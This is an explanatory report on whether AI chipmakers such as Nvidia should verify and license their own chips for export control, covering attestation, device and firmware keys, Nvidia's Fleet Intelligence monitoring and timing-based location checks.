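# Should chipmakers verify and license their own AI chips?

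## What would it mean for a chipmaker to verify and license its own chips?

AI chips are processors built for the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Under several proposals for governing AI, a chip would produce a signed report of its identity and settings, someone would check the report, and a regulator or customer would act on the result. In some designs, the chip would also need a signed licence, renewed from time to time, to keep running at full speed. The chipmaker, such as Nvidia or AMD, is the company that designs and sells the chip and controls its keys and low-level software, though another company usually manufactures it. A chipmaker verifies its own chips if it checks the reports itself, and licenses them if it signs the licences.

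### Why governments want evidence from chips

Most of the demand for chipmakers to verify and license their own chips comes from export controls. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces those controls, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and intermittently widened the restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose as limiting the ability of companies headquartered in China to get the computing power they need for frontier AI models, military or civilian. A firm that wants to ship a restricted chip must apply to BIS for an export licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for exports from the United States to China of Nvidia's H200, AMD's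 MI325X and weaker chips, and the agency now reviews those applications case by case. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. BIS still presumes denial for stronger chips.

These rules rely on paperwork, which smugglers can forge. Diversion is the movement of export-controlled chips to an unauthorised buyer or country. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) describes a case in which prosecutors allege that the owner of a Californian technology company used false documents and shipments through third countries to get more than $300 million of servers into China. The allegations have not yet led to a conviction. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had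 brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 units, so the bottom of the range is based on known cases, while the higher figures are based on an inference about undetected smuggling.

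Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, though customs records can also disagree for innocent reasons. A chip that could prove its identity and rough location would give BIS evidence from the chip itself. The agency now relies heavily on what shippers and buyers declare.

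The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to know who uses chips as well as where they are, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country and use them over the internet. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026, therefore requires an export licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries on a significant scale. The law firm Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of raw speed. About 570 of the fastest chips in the class that BIS opened to case-by-case review in January would reach it. BIS also now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, but exempts US-headquartered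 companies there if they meet reporting requirements.

As the new rule shows, a report on a chip's identity and software does not reveal who is renting it, so customer records still matter. Nvidia has nonetheless taken on some verification. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company announced on November 30 that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence.

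A more distant reason is that governments might limit AI development itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with a cap on the computing power used in a single training run. No such agreement exists. To verify one, governments would have to locate the chips, set aside data centres too small to matter, and establish that the rest were not conducting a forbidden run. A data centre might show this by keeping a record of its chips' work and letting a verifier re-run a sample of it. The chip-hours left unexplained would have to be too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras straight away if the host country let them in. Reports from the chips themselves would require less physical access, but Scher and Thiergart expected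 them to need new or additional hardware that is harder to tamper with.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains why so many proposals focus on hardware. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. Few firms make high-end AI chips for data centres, and these were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, so rules aimed at them would leave nearly all other computing alone. The chipmaker is an obvious candidate to do the checking because one firm's design decisions affect most of the chips that a regulator would care about.

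### One signed report, from chip to regulator

Chip evidence relies on digital signatures. A signer has two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. The signer uses the secret key and a message to compute a short string of data, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

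Nvidia's recent data-centre chips each already contain a device key, a secret key unique to that chip. The chip uses this key to sign an attestation, a report of its identity, firmware and settings. Firmware is the low-level software that controls how the chip behaves, so altered firmware could falsify whatever else the chip reported. The chip runs only firmware signed with the chipmaker's key.

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the usual vocabulary for exchanging such reports. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published it as non-binding guidance, and it applies to routers and bank servers as well as AI chips. The attester is the device that produces the report. The verifier judges whether the report is acceptable. The relying party, such as a regulator or a cloud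 customer, acts on the verifier's result.

Suppose a regulator has approved the sale of two thousand chips to a data centre in Malaysia and wants to know, a year later, whether they still run approved firmware. Each time a chip starts, a small piece of permanent code measures the first layer of firmware before launching it, by computing a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered that layer. The first layer then measures the next, and so on. To check a chip, the verifier sends it a fresh random number, so that the data centre cannot answer with an old report. The chip puts the fingerprints, its identity and the random number into a report and signs it with the device key.

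The verifier must confirm that the signature comes from a genuine chip and not from a laptop imitating one. To do this, it needs an endorsement, typically a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the chip's public key. It then compares the fingerprints with reference values, which are the manufacturer's published fingerprints for genuine firmware. It also applies a policy, which might reject genuine but outdated firmware with a known flaw. If these checks pass, the verifier signs a result, which goes to the regulator. The regulator confirms the verifier's signature and decides under its own policy whether to file the result, send an inspector, or hold back the next shipment.

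The chip's report can reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the chip sends its report to the verifier and presents the result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the chip sends its report to the regulator, which forwards it unread to the verifier and gets a result back. The background-check model has an advantage for a regulator unsure of its verifier, because the regulator holds the original report and could send a copy to someone else for a second opinion. Both models need a reachable verifier, so a firm that only runs the verifier can still stop the flow of results by switching off its servers.

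All of this depends on the device key staying inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that an attacker who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. Location is an extra measurement that the basic report need not include. Verifying it often involves timing a chip's replies to servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

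### Four jobs that one firm need not combine

"Verifying and licensing" covers four jobs, and the case for giving each of them to a chipmaker is different.

| Job | What its holder does | Role in the IETF document |
|---|---|---|
| Vouching | Certifies that a device key belongs to a genuine chip and publishes the reference values | Endorser and reference value provider |
| Checking | Compares a chip's report with those records and issues a result | Verifier |
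| Deciding | Determines what follows from the result | Relying party |
| Licensing | Signs the licences without which a chip does not fully work | None |

"Licence" has two meanings here. An export licence is a government's permission to ship a chip, while a chip licence is a small signed file that the chip itself checks. In offline licensing, a design that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, and it checks the signature without a network connection. Whoever controls the licence key, the secret key used to sign these files, can let a chip's permission lapse by declining to sign the next one. Chipmakers apply to the government for export licences, but if a chipmaker controlled the licence key, its customers would apply to it for chip licences.

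One firm can perform every step. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that installs a valuable AI model, in encrypted form, on devices it sells. The manufacturer's own service examines each device's report and releases the key needed to use the model only if the device passes. The manufacturer would normally vouch for the hardware as well. Few people object, because the manufacturer is protecting its own property. The arrangement looks different when the manufacturer is checking its customers to protect a government's interests.

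The same document allows any other division of the roles. A chipmaker could only vouch for its chips, leaving a regulator to run its own verifier with the maker's certificates and reference values. Or it could run the verifier and return bare results, such as "genuine chip, firmware two versions old", leaving the regulator to decide whether that firmware was too old. The party that writes the verifier's policy need not be the party that operates it, so a regulator could also write rules for the chipmaker's servers to apply. With licences, the key holder might sign whatever a regulator had approved. But the key holder could still refuse to sign, or sign a licence that nobody had approved, so the regulator's decision would bind only as far as the regulator could control or audit the signing.

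Vouching for chips is the hardest job to take away from the manufacturer, but a verifier can rely on the manufacturer less often. Birkholz and colleagues describe verifiers that store the keys of individual devices, after either asking the manufacturer once or analysing the device's security themselves. The verifier then trusts only those devices, not others the manufacturer might certify later.

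US export policy already bars manufacturers from doing one kind of check themselves. Under the January rule, before an H200 or similar chip is exported to China, an American laboratory must confirm that its performance matches the licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to have no ties to manufacturers and no financial interest in the sale, and the laboratory picks its own sample from each batch. Its work ends before export, so a chip that passes could still be diverted later.

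### Who might do the work

Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips, and AMD is its main American rival. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres, and Huawei leads in China. A national regulator or an international body could verify and license chips instead of the chipmaker. In the United States, the regulator would most naturally be BIS. Governments would have to create the international body, perhaps modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites.

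Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice someone makes about a system, from trustworthiness, a quality of the system. A government might choose to trust a chipmaker's results only because it could get no others. Whether the firm deserves that trust, and would accept the job, depends on access, commercial incentive, the firm's own refusal, and its exposure to governments.

A chipmaker has better access than any other verifier because it controls the keys and signs the firmware, and others have to start from what it supplies. But its commercial incentives mostly make it a less suitable verifier, because the customers whose chips it would check are the ones who will buy its next generation. O'Gara and colleagues argue that government bodies are more likely to pursue safety free of commercial influence. They had AI developers in mind, but the argument also applies to firms that sell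 chips. They also point out that a chipmaker could gain from monitoring, for instance by catching buyers who train AI on cheap gaming chips against its terms of service.

Nvidia publicly rejects kill switches, which let someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, and backdoors, which are hidden ways to bypass the owner's control of a chip. This position bears far more on licensing than on vouching, because vouching doesn't require the power to stop a chip. A firm that could decide which chips run, in every country where it sells them, would also face pressure from governments that wanted a rival's chips stopped or their own left alone.

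## What can a chipmaker see and do that no one else can?

Nvidia already sells attestation as part of a product called confidential computing, so its data-centre chips show in some detail what access a chipmaker has. Confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced on the H100 in 2023, lets a customer run an AI model on rented chips without the data centre's staff being able to read the model or its data. Attestation gives the customer proof that the chip and its firmware are genuine before they send anything secret. A regulator would want much the same proof, but to check up on the chip's owner rather than to protect a customer.

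### Giving each chip an identity

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different device key into each H100's fuses, which are switches that can be set only once. According to the company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), Nvidia keeps the matching public key and destroys all copies of the secret one.

Customers have to trust that copies of a chip's key have been destroyed. Anyone with a surviving copy could forge the chip's reports. An auditor could watch the equipment that generates the keys, but inspecting it afterwards would not prove that nobody had copied them.

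Some designs let the owner help create an identity key. A draft standard from the Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, describes chips with spare fuses into which the owner can burn random data on delivery. The chip combines this data with its factory secret to derive another identity key. A thief who had copied the factory secret before delivery could not compute the new key.

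A verifier also needs certificates that connect the key to Nvidia. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the H100's certificates by intercepting the software that fetches them, and found a chain of five. Nvidia signs the root certificate itself. The next two certificates are for the chip model and the "provisioner", the authority that certifies individual chips, and the fourth is the chip's own identity certificate. The fifth covers an attestation key, which the chip derives from its fused secret and the fingerprints of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The chip signs its reports with this attestation key and uses the device key only to certify it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same reliance on the manufacturer's root in Blackwell, the generation after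 the H100's.

Whoever controls Nvidia's root key could certify any device, even a laptop, as an Nvidia chip. But lower-level authorities can do the daily certifying. *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (Nvidia, 2026) describes how this works for Nvidia's network switches. Below the root authority is an intermediate authority at headquarters, and below that is a separate authority for each manufacturing facility, which certifies the devices made there. An independent inspector could hold a key at the facility level and certify only chips it had seen. Nvidia could still certify other chips without the inspector, so verifiers would have to require the inspector's certificate.

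A second certificate, issued after delivery, would further reduce reliance on Nvidia. Under the Open Compute Project's draft, whose contributors include employees of Nvidia, AMD and Google, a data-centre operator relies on the vendor's certificate once, when the chip arrives, and then issues its own. The operator's verifiers then check only for the operator's root, so a later theft of the vendor's root key would not affect chips already in place. A chip can hold certificates from several bodies at once, so a regulator could issue one too.

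The regulator could even certify an identity key that the chip derives partly from its early firmware. If Nvidia changed that firmware, the key would change too, and the regulator would have to review the new version and issue a new certificate before the two matched again. The draft is unfinished, and not all of Nvidia's products allow for it. According to Nvidia's documentation for the same switches, the separate security chips that guard their start-up can carry only Nvidia's own certificates.

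### Controlling the firmware

Nvidia both writes and signs the H100's firmware. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* describes how Nvidia protected its firmware over several generations, starting with authentication on the V100 and later adding encryption and a way to revoke old versions. Nvidia says the encryption, which began with the T4, is meant to stop attackers from searching the code for flaws. The encryption also prevents honest reviewers from searching it.

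Gu and colleagues pieced together the H100's startup sequence. The chip's permanent code checks the firmware of a small security processor. If the circuit board has a separate controller, that controller checks the firmware too. The security processor then checks the first piece of code for the processor that manages the rest of the chip, and that piece checks the rest of the code. Much of this firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, the software through which a server uses the chip.

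The firmware signing key gives its holder more power over chips already in use than any other key. Its holder could issue firmware that misreported the chip's settings or let the chip run without a licence. Verifiers would normally catch unfamiliar firmware by its fingerprint, but Nvidia also publishes the list of approved fingerprints, so it could add the new one.

Giving the key to a regulator would only move this power to the regulator. Threshold signing, which splits a key so that several parties must agree before anything is signed, would be safer. Nvidia and an outside body could each hold a share, and existing chips would accept the result because it is an ordinary signature. Nvidia would have to destroy its complete copy of the key, and outsiders would again have to trust that it had. The outside body would also need to read the source code to know what it was approving.

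Reference values are much easier to share. An H100's report contains 64 measurement records. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads Nvidia's signed file of reference values for each, and compares those values with the records. An IETF wiki page gives a one-line command for downloading such a file for one of Nvidia's network adapters. A laboratory could also make its own list by running each driver and firmware release on a chip it trusted and recording the measurements.

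However, a laboratory working alone could misread what it recorded. Nvidia's *SecureAI Attestation Advisory* explains why some genuine chips were failing attestation. Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently turn off a faulty memory channel by programming fuses, so the owner can keep using the chip instead of returning it. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the change as legitimate. Nvidia knew the cause and released a driver that fixed the problem, whereas an outsider might have suspected tampering.

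Nvidia's engineers also choose what the chip measures. Recording its full state would be impractical, so they picked the settings they considered most important for security. Whoever runs the verifier gets no information about the rest of the chip's state.

Nvidia can withdraw its approval as well as give it. During a check, the verifier queries Nvidia's online service for the status of the certificates in the chain. The possible statuses are valid, revoked or unknown, according to Nvidia's *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (2026). Nvidia can also revoke its approval of a particular driver or firmware version. Users must then switch to a version that has not been revoked, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* describes a milder measure, in which Nvidia puts a certificate on hold and the result carries a warning.

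Revoking a chip's certificate does not switch the chip off. A careful customer's software would not send it secret work, but the chip could still do ordinary work. Revocation is much weaker than refusing a licence because its effect depends on how those who rely on the certificate respond.

A regulator could keep its own list of chips to reject, such as those from a stolen shipment, and have its verifier reject them regardless of the response from Nvidia's service. The regulator would have more trouble finding out which device keys had leaked, because researchers who discover flaws that expose keys normally report them to Nvidia.

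### Running the checks

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service does the verifier's whole job online. The customer's software sends the service the chip's signed report and certificates and gets back a signed result.

In its introduction to the service, Nvidia discloses that it collects IP addresses, along with certificates that uniquely identify each chip. It can therefore connect a particular chip with a network address on a particular day. The address may not show where the chip is, since a customer can send requests through a server in another country. Nvidia promises to delete the addresses and certificates when it no longer needs them to run the service, maintain security or fix problems.

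Customers can also do the comparison themselves. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes software that runs on the customer's machine but still contacts Nvidia for reference values and certificate status. For sites with no internet connection, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores copies of both. The copies go out of date, so a chip might still pass hours after Nvidia revokes its certificate.

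Nvidia keeps some control over these outside verifiers through its contracts. Trust Outpost requires an agreement with the company. Nvidia's terms, last modified in September 2026, require a paid licence for any commercial use of its confidential computing software, and customers must keep usage records that Nvidia may audit. Customers must also let their own users go directly to Nvidia for a check, which helps a tenant who doesn't trust its cloud company. Nvidia also announced that, from August 2025, it would slow requests to its attestation services made without an account key.

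If BIS ran its own verifier and Nvidia stopped cooperating, BIS could keep checking chips with existing firmware, using the root certificate and the reference values it had already downloaded. It would immediately stop receiving updates about revoked certificates. When data centres installed the next driver, BIS would have no approved reference values for it, and would have to produce its own or treat every updated chip as suspect.

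### Designs, flaws and customer records

Much of a chipmaker's advantage comes from knowing how the chip works. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the H100's security system from patents, a conference talk, a forum post and the public parts of Nvidia's driver code. These sources sometimes conflicted. Nvidia's engineers said in the talk that one component handled attestation, but in the company's patents it was a different one.

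The researchers also made about four million reads of the H100's control registers, the small storage cells through which a server reads and changes the chip's settings. In confidential mode, 1,042 locations still returned nonzero values, and the researchers could not establish what most of them did or whether exposing them was safe. They asked Nvidia to explain what an engineer with the design files could have looked up.

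Gu and colleagues did find flaws without the files. The H100 encrypts the management commands it exchanges with the server but leaves most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable. An attacker who controlled the server could alter some of that data to repeat, drop or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues recommended encrypting the data and reported their findings to Nvidia. Only Nvidia can sign new firmware for the chip. It depends on owners to install a fix, but it can revoke the old version so that verifiers reject it.

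Nvidia could let a government laboratory read its design files under a confidentiality agreement, so the laboratory would know what Nvidia meant to build. Confirming that a finished chip matches those files is much harder, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists it as an open research problem. Nvidia faces the same problem, because another company fabricates its chips. The paper proposes open-source designs for the security features alone, which outsiders could examine without Nvidia publishing the rest of the chip's design.

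The chipmaker also has ordinary commercial records, which might help a regulator sooner. Nvidia can record which serial numbers it shipped to which buyer, which chips came back for repair, and who asked for technical support. A repair request from a country where Nvidia had sold no such chips would give an investigator a good lead. Nvidia could give these records to a regulator or let the regulator audit them. But Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and distributors, so the buyer in its sales records is often one or two sales removed from the company that runs the chip.

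### What Intel gave up and what it kept

Intel has already separated some of these jobs. In 2015 it introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which let a processor run a program in memory that the machine's operator cannot read. At first, anyone checking that such a program was running on a genuine processor had to send a report from the processor to Intel's online service, which returned a signed result. This did not suit data centres without internet access, or companies that did not want to leave the check to Intel.

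In 2018 Intel offered an alternative that let data centres check reports themselves. It issued an ordinary certificate for each processor and provided downloadable lists of revoked certificates and current security versions. Microsoft used this to build a checking service for its Azure cloud. Intel closed its original service in 2025.

Intel let independent verifiers do the checking but kept nearly every other role. It still held the root key, issued the certificates and signed the updates. It also kept a copy of the secret from which each processor derives its certification key, whereas Nvidia reports destroying its copies. When researchers found a new flaw in SGX, the verifiers had to wait for Intel to publish which security versions fixed it.

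Intel also loosened a control that resembled licensing. Early SGX processors ran a finished protected program only if Intel had approved its developer. Later ones let the machine's owner choose a different approver, and the standard version of Linux supports SGX only on processors with that option. A company can therefore certify a processor's identity without also deciding what the processor may run.

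AMD left the checking to others from early on. Customers who use Secure Encrypted Virtualization, the confidential computing feature on its server processors, can download a processor's certificate from AMD and verify the report with their own software. AMD still controls the root key and signs the firmware, as Intel does.

Nvidia's arrangement is now close to Intel's later one, but an outside verifier such as Intel still needs Nvidia's service or data to check an Nvidia chip. According to Intel's documentation (2026), its Trust Authority service, which checks several kinds of hardware, normally verifies the Intel processor itself and forwards the Nvidia chip's report to Nvidia. If Nvidia's service is down, the customer gets no result. Intel can instead run a local verifier for the Nvidia chip, which avoids that problem but still takes its reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

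The table shows how far Nvidia could transfer each of its powers to an outsider. "Hand over" means an outsider could do the job alone, "share" means Nvidia and an outsider could both take part or hold copies, and "audit" means an outsider could only examine what Nvidia had done.

| What the chipmaker holds | How far it could move | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Creating device keys | Audit; share if the chip lets owners add a secret of their own | Nobody can prove that no copy exists |
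| Certifying device keys | Share | The first certificate still depends on the chipmaker's root |
| Signing firmware | Share, by splitting the key | The other signer must understand the code |
| Publishing reference values | Share | Each release needs new values, and repairs can change measurements |
| Revoking certificates | Share, through separate lists | The chipmaker usually hears of leaked keys first |
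| Checking reports | Hand over | The verifier needs fresh records from the chipmaker |
| Design files and knowledge of flaws | Share in confidence | A finished chip may not match its design |
| Writing patches | Audit | Outsiders lack the code and the expertise |
| Sales, repair and support records | Share or audit | They may not identify the final user |

### What others can learn without the chipmaker

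A chipmaker has better access than anyone else for tasks that require its signing keys or detailed knowledge of its designs. Whether a report is believable depends on those tasks. Someone else is often better placed to establish other facts that a regulator might want.

A cloud operator knows which building its chips are in, how much power they draw, and who pays for them. It can also read their serial numbers from the hardware without Nvidia's help. But the operator may be the company under suspicion, which weakens this evidence. An inspector with the physical access that Scher and Thiergart discuss could collect much of the same evidence, but would still benefit from Nvidia's list of the serial numbers it had shipped there.

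A government laboratory can buy chips, measure their performance and take some of them apart. Taking chips apart destroys them, which is acceptable when testing a sample to see whether a whole batch has a weakness, but it would be a poor way to check two thousand chips in daily use. For those, the laboratory would have to rely on signed reports, and therefore on Nvidia's certificates unless it had certified the chips itself beforehand.

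Independent researchers can test whether attestation works as described. Census Labs, a security company, tried it on Google's cloud with Intel processors and Nvidia H100s, and the core steps worked as expected. The company used open-source tools but also Intel's and Nvidia's online services, so its results depended partly on the companies whose hardware it was testing.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to identify a chip without any key from its maker. A customer renting the chip runs a program that times how quickly different parts of its memory respond. The timings differ slightly between chips, so they can serve as a fingerprint, and the method adds evidence of where the machine is on the network. It works on a consumer graphics card, which Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover. The fingerprint could show that a chip is the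 same one measured earlier, but not that its firmware is genuine, and somebody has to measure the chip before it goes missing.

### What the chipmaker cannot see

Nvidia does not automatically receive a report from every chip it has sold. A chip sends a report only when software requests one, and a customer who uses a local verifier with stored records need not contact Nvidia during the check. A smuggler could avoid ever requesting a report. But a missing report is poor evidence of smuggling, because many honest owners have no use for confidential computing and so may not request reports either.

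Even daily reports from a chip don't show who is renting it or why. Nertney calls it impractical to vet every potential user of the large cloud services. The cloud companies, not Nvidia, open those users' accounts.

BIS needs to know who is renting the chips to enforce its November rule on remote access. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, may give the company more information about the machines, but the cloud companies still hold the contracts with tenants. An H100 rented to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur and one rented to a front company for a Chinese AI developer could produce equally valid reports, with the same firmware and settings. An investigator would need the cloud company's payment records, and probably the front company's ownership papers, to tell the two tenants apart.

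## What does Nvidia already check, and how reliable is the result?

Nvidia checks some of its customers' chips through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service, and by visiting their sites. Data-centre operators use the service to find idle, overheating or faulty chips, and Nvidia now also offers it as a way to detect smuggling. Passing its check is good evidence that a recent chip is genuine, and reply times can show roughly where the chip is. The service is much less useful against owners who want to hide their chips.

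### From an option to a requirement

In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Nvidia acknowledged the same year that it could build a system to send limited information about a chip's location and configuration, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* By December it had built one and was demonstrating it privately. A Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), describes software that customers could choose to install. The software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers.

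Nvidia published its own description of the service a day later, in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. The company stressed that customers would install the service themselves, and that the software could not change how a chip worked. The description's only mention of location was that customers could group their machines by site. Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026.

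Participation became less voluntary in November. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that computing companies in the region now had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds outside the United States. Three days later, Huang told a Senate committee that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In written testimony, he said that Fleet Intelligence helps detect smuggling but that no company could stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

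Nvidia may have thought location checks were feasible well before it required them. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would make such checks compulsory. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could implement the checks, though never in writing. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's request to confirm this. Nvidia's trade association had called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March.

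### What the tool collects and what the chip signs

To use Fleet Intelligence, a customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads each chip's power use, temperature, speed, workload and errors, along with the state of the server's processor, disks, network and drivers. It sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer views them on a dashboard. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can see what it sends.

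Both Nvidia and the customer therefore hold the data. Some of it could be commercially sensitive, because a neocloud's workload figures suggest how much of its capacity it has rented out. The agent collects data only about machines, so Nvidia does not learn from it who the tenants are.

The chip signs only a small part of this information. Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization* describes an integrity check that runs daily or whenever the customer requests it. The agent gets an attestation from the chip and sends it to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or fail result to Fleet Intelligence. A pass means the attestation came from a genuine Nvidia chip whose firmware and settings matched what Nvidia expects.

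Nvidia does not mention any chip signature on the other readings, which come from software on a server that the customer controls. This hardly matters for maintenance, because an operator has little reason to falsify its own temperature readings. But an operator under audit might gain a great deal by making missing chips appear to be in heavy use. BIS would therefore have good reason to trust the attestation much more than the rest of the dashboard.

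Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, Blackwell, and Vera Rubin, the newest. It offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and Nvidia's installation guide confirms that the agent runs on Hopper chips without it. An H100 has a device key and signs reports for confidential computing, so its hardware does not prevent it from signing them for Fleet Intelligence. Ampere, the generation before Hopper, is not supported, although Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reported that Nvidia was considering the location feature for both Ampere and Hopper.

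This leaves a large gap, because many smuggled chips are H100s or older. For those chips, Fleet Intelligence can show what the server's software reports but has no signed proof that a particular chip is present.

On newer chips, the tool has one clear advantage over the confidential computing checks, which is that its attestation works on machines that are not in confidential mode, according to the same guide. Previously, an owner with no secrets to protect had little reason to request a report from a chip. If Nvidia enforces its requirement, a non-US neocloud with Blackwell chips will produce a report for each chip every day, and a missing report will become more suspicious.

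### What BIS would get

Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, so the customer would normally show BIS the results. For example, BIS might ask a neocloud in Malaysia to account for two thousand chips bought under an export licence. The neocloud could download a report of its chips and their latest integrity checks, and BIS could compare it with the licence and Nvidia's shipping records. But the neocloud could alter the downloaded file, so BIS would do better to get the results from Nvidia, or to ask for the attestation service's signed results and check the signatures itself.

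Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, writes that the records feed BIS audits. Nvidia has not said that it will send them to BIS directly. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) lists this among several matters that the company left open:

- Nvidia gave no date by which neoclouds must comply.
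- It did not name the chip models covered. If they include Hopper chips, much of the evidence will be unsigned.
- It did not say what would happen to a neocloud that refused.
- It did not say whether BIS would receive any data outside an audit.

Nvidia also did not say whether the requirement applies to chips already in use. Voltgrid News reads it as a condition of buying new chips, in which case it would not apply to a neocloud that already had all the chips it needed.

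A neocloud that refused could lose its partner status or its future supply. Nvidia can cut off supply quickly, and may recently have done so for a different reason. *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other server makers to suspend shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, where BIS had begun to require export licences. Some sellers would cooperate without a threat. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which sells servers in Malaysia, told Martin that the firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for chips.

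Nvidia has made only general promises to share data with the government. In his testimony, Huang committed the company to sharing information, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Says Huang Faced About 15 Hours of Congressional Questioning* (2026) reports that a new intelligence team at Nvidia will coordinate with governments on possible diversions. Neither promise specifies which records Nvidia would hand over, or how soon. If two hundred chips stopped reporting one night, Nvidia could notice the next day, but BIS might not find out until its next audit.

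### How many chips it covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and that the number is growing. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not published how many of its chips are in use, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact share covered.

Fleet Intelligence probably monitors a small share of Nvidia's chips. According to Nvidia's launch post, the company runs hundreds of thousands of chips in its own cloud service, which must be considerably more than Fleet Intelligence covers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory location checks, estimates that 140,000 advanced chips were diverted to China in 2024. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling through 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents. That isn't a count of chips, because one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. Even so, smugglers have probably moved more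 computing power into China than Fleet Intelligence now monitors anywhere.

The 100,000 chips are also unlikely to be typical, because most of their owners probably volunteered. Early users included the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, and Lambda's chief scientist praised the tool for catching failures. Companies that enrol their chips to reduce downtime are not the ones BIS most needs to find. Nvidia has not said how many of the 100,000 chips support attestation.

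### How far a reply time narrows the location

The physics behind timing-based location checks is simple. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip can be no further away than

**200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.**

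A reply after 1 millisecond means the chip is within 100 km of the landmark, and a reply after 10 milliseconds means it is within 1,000 km.

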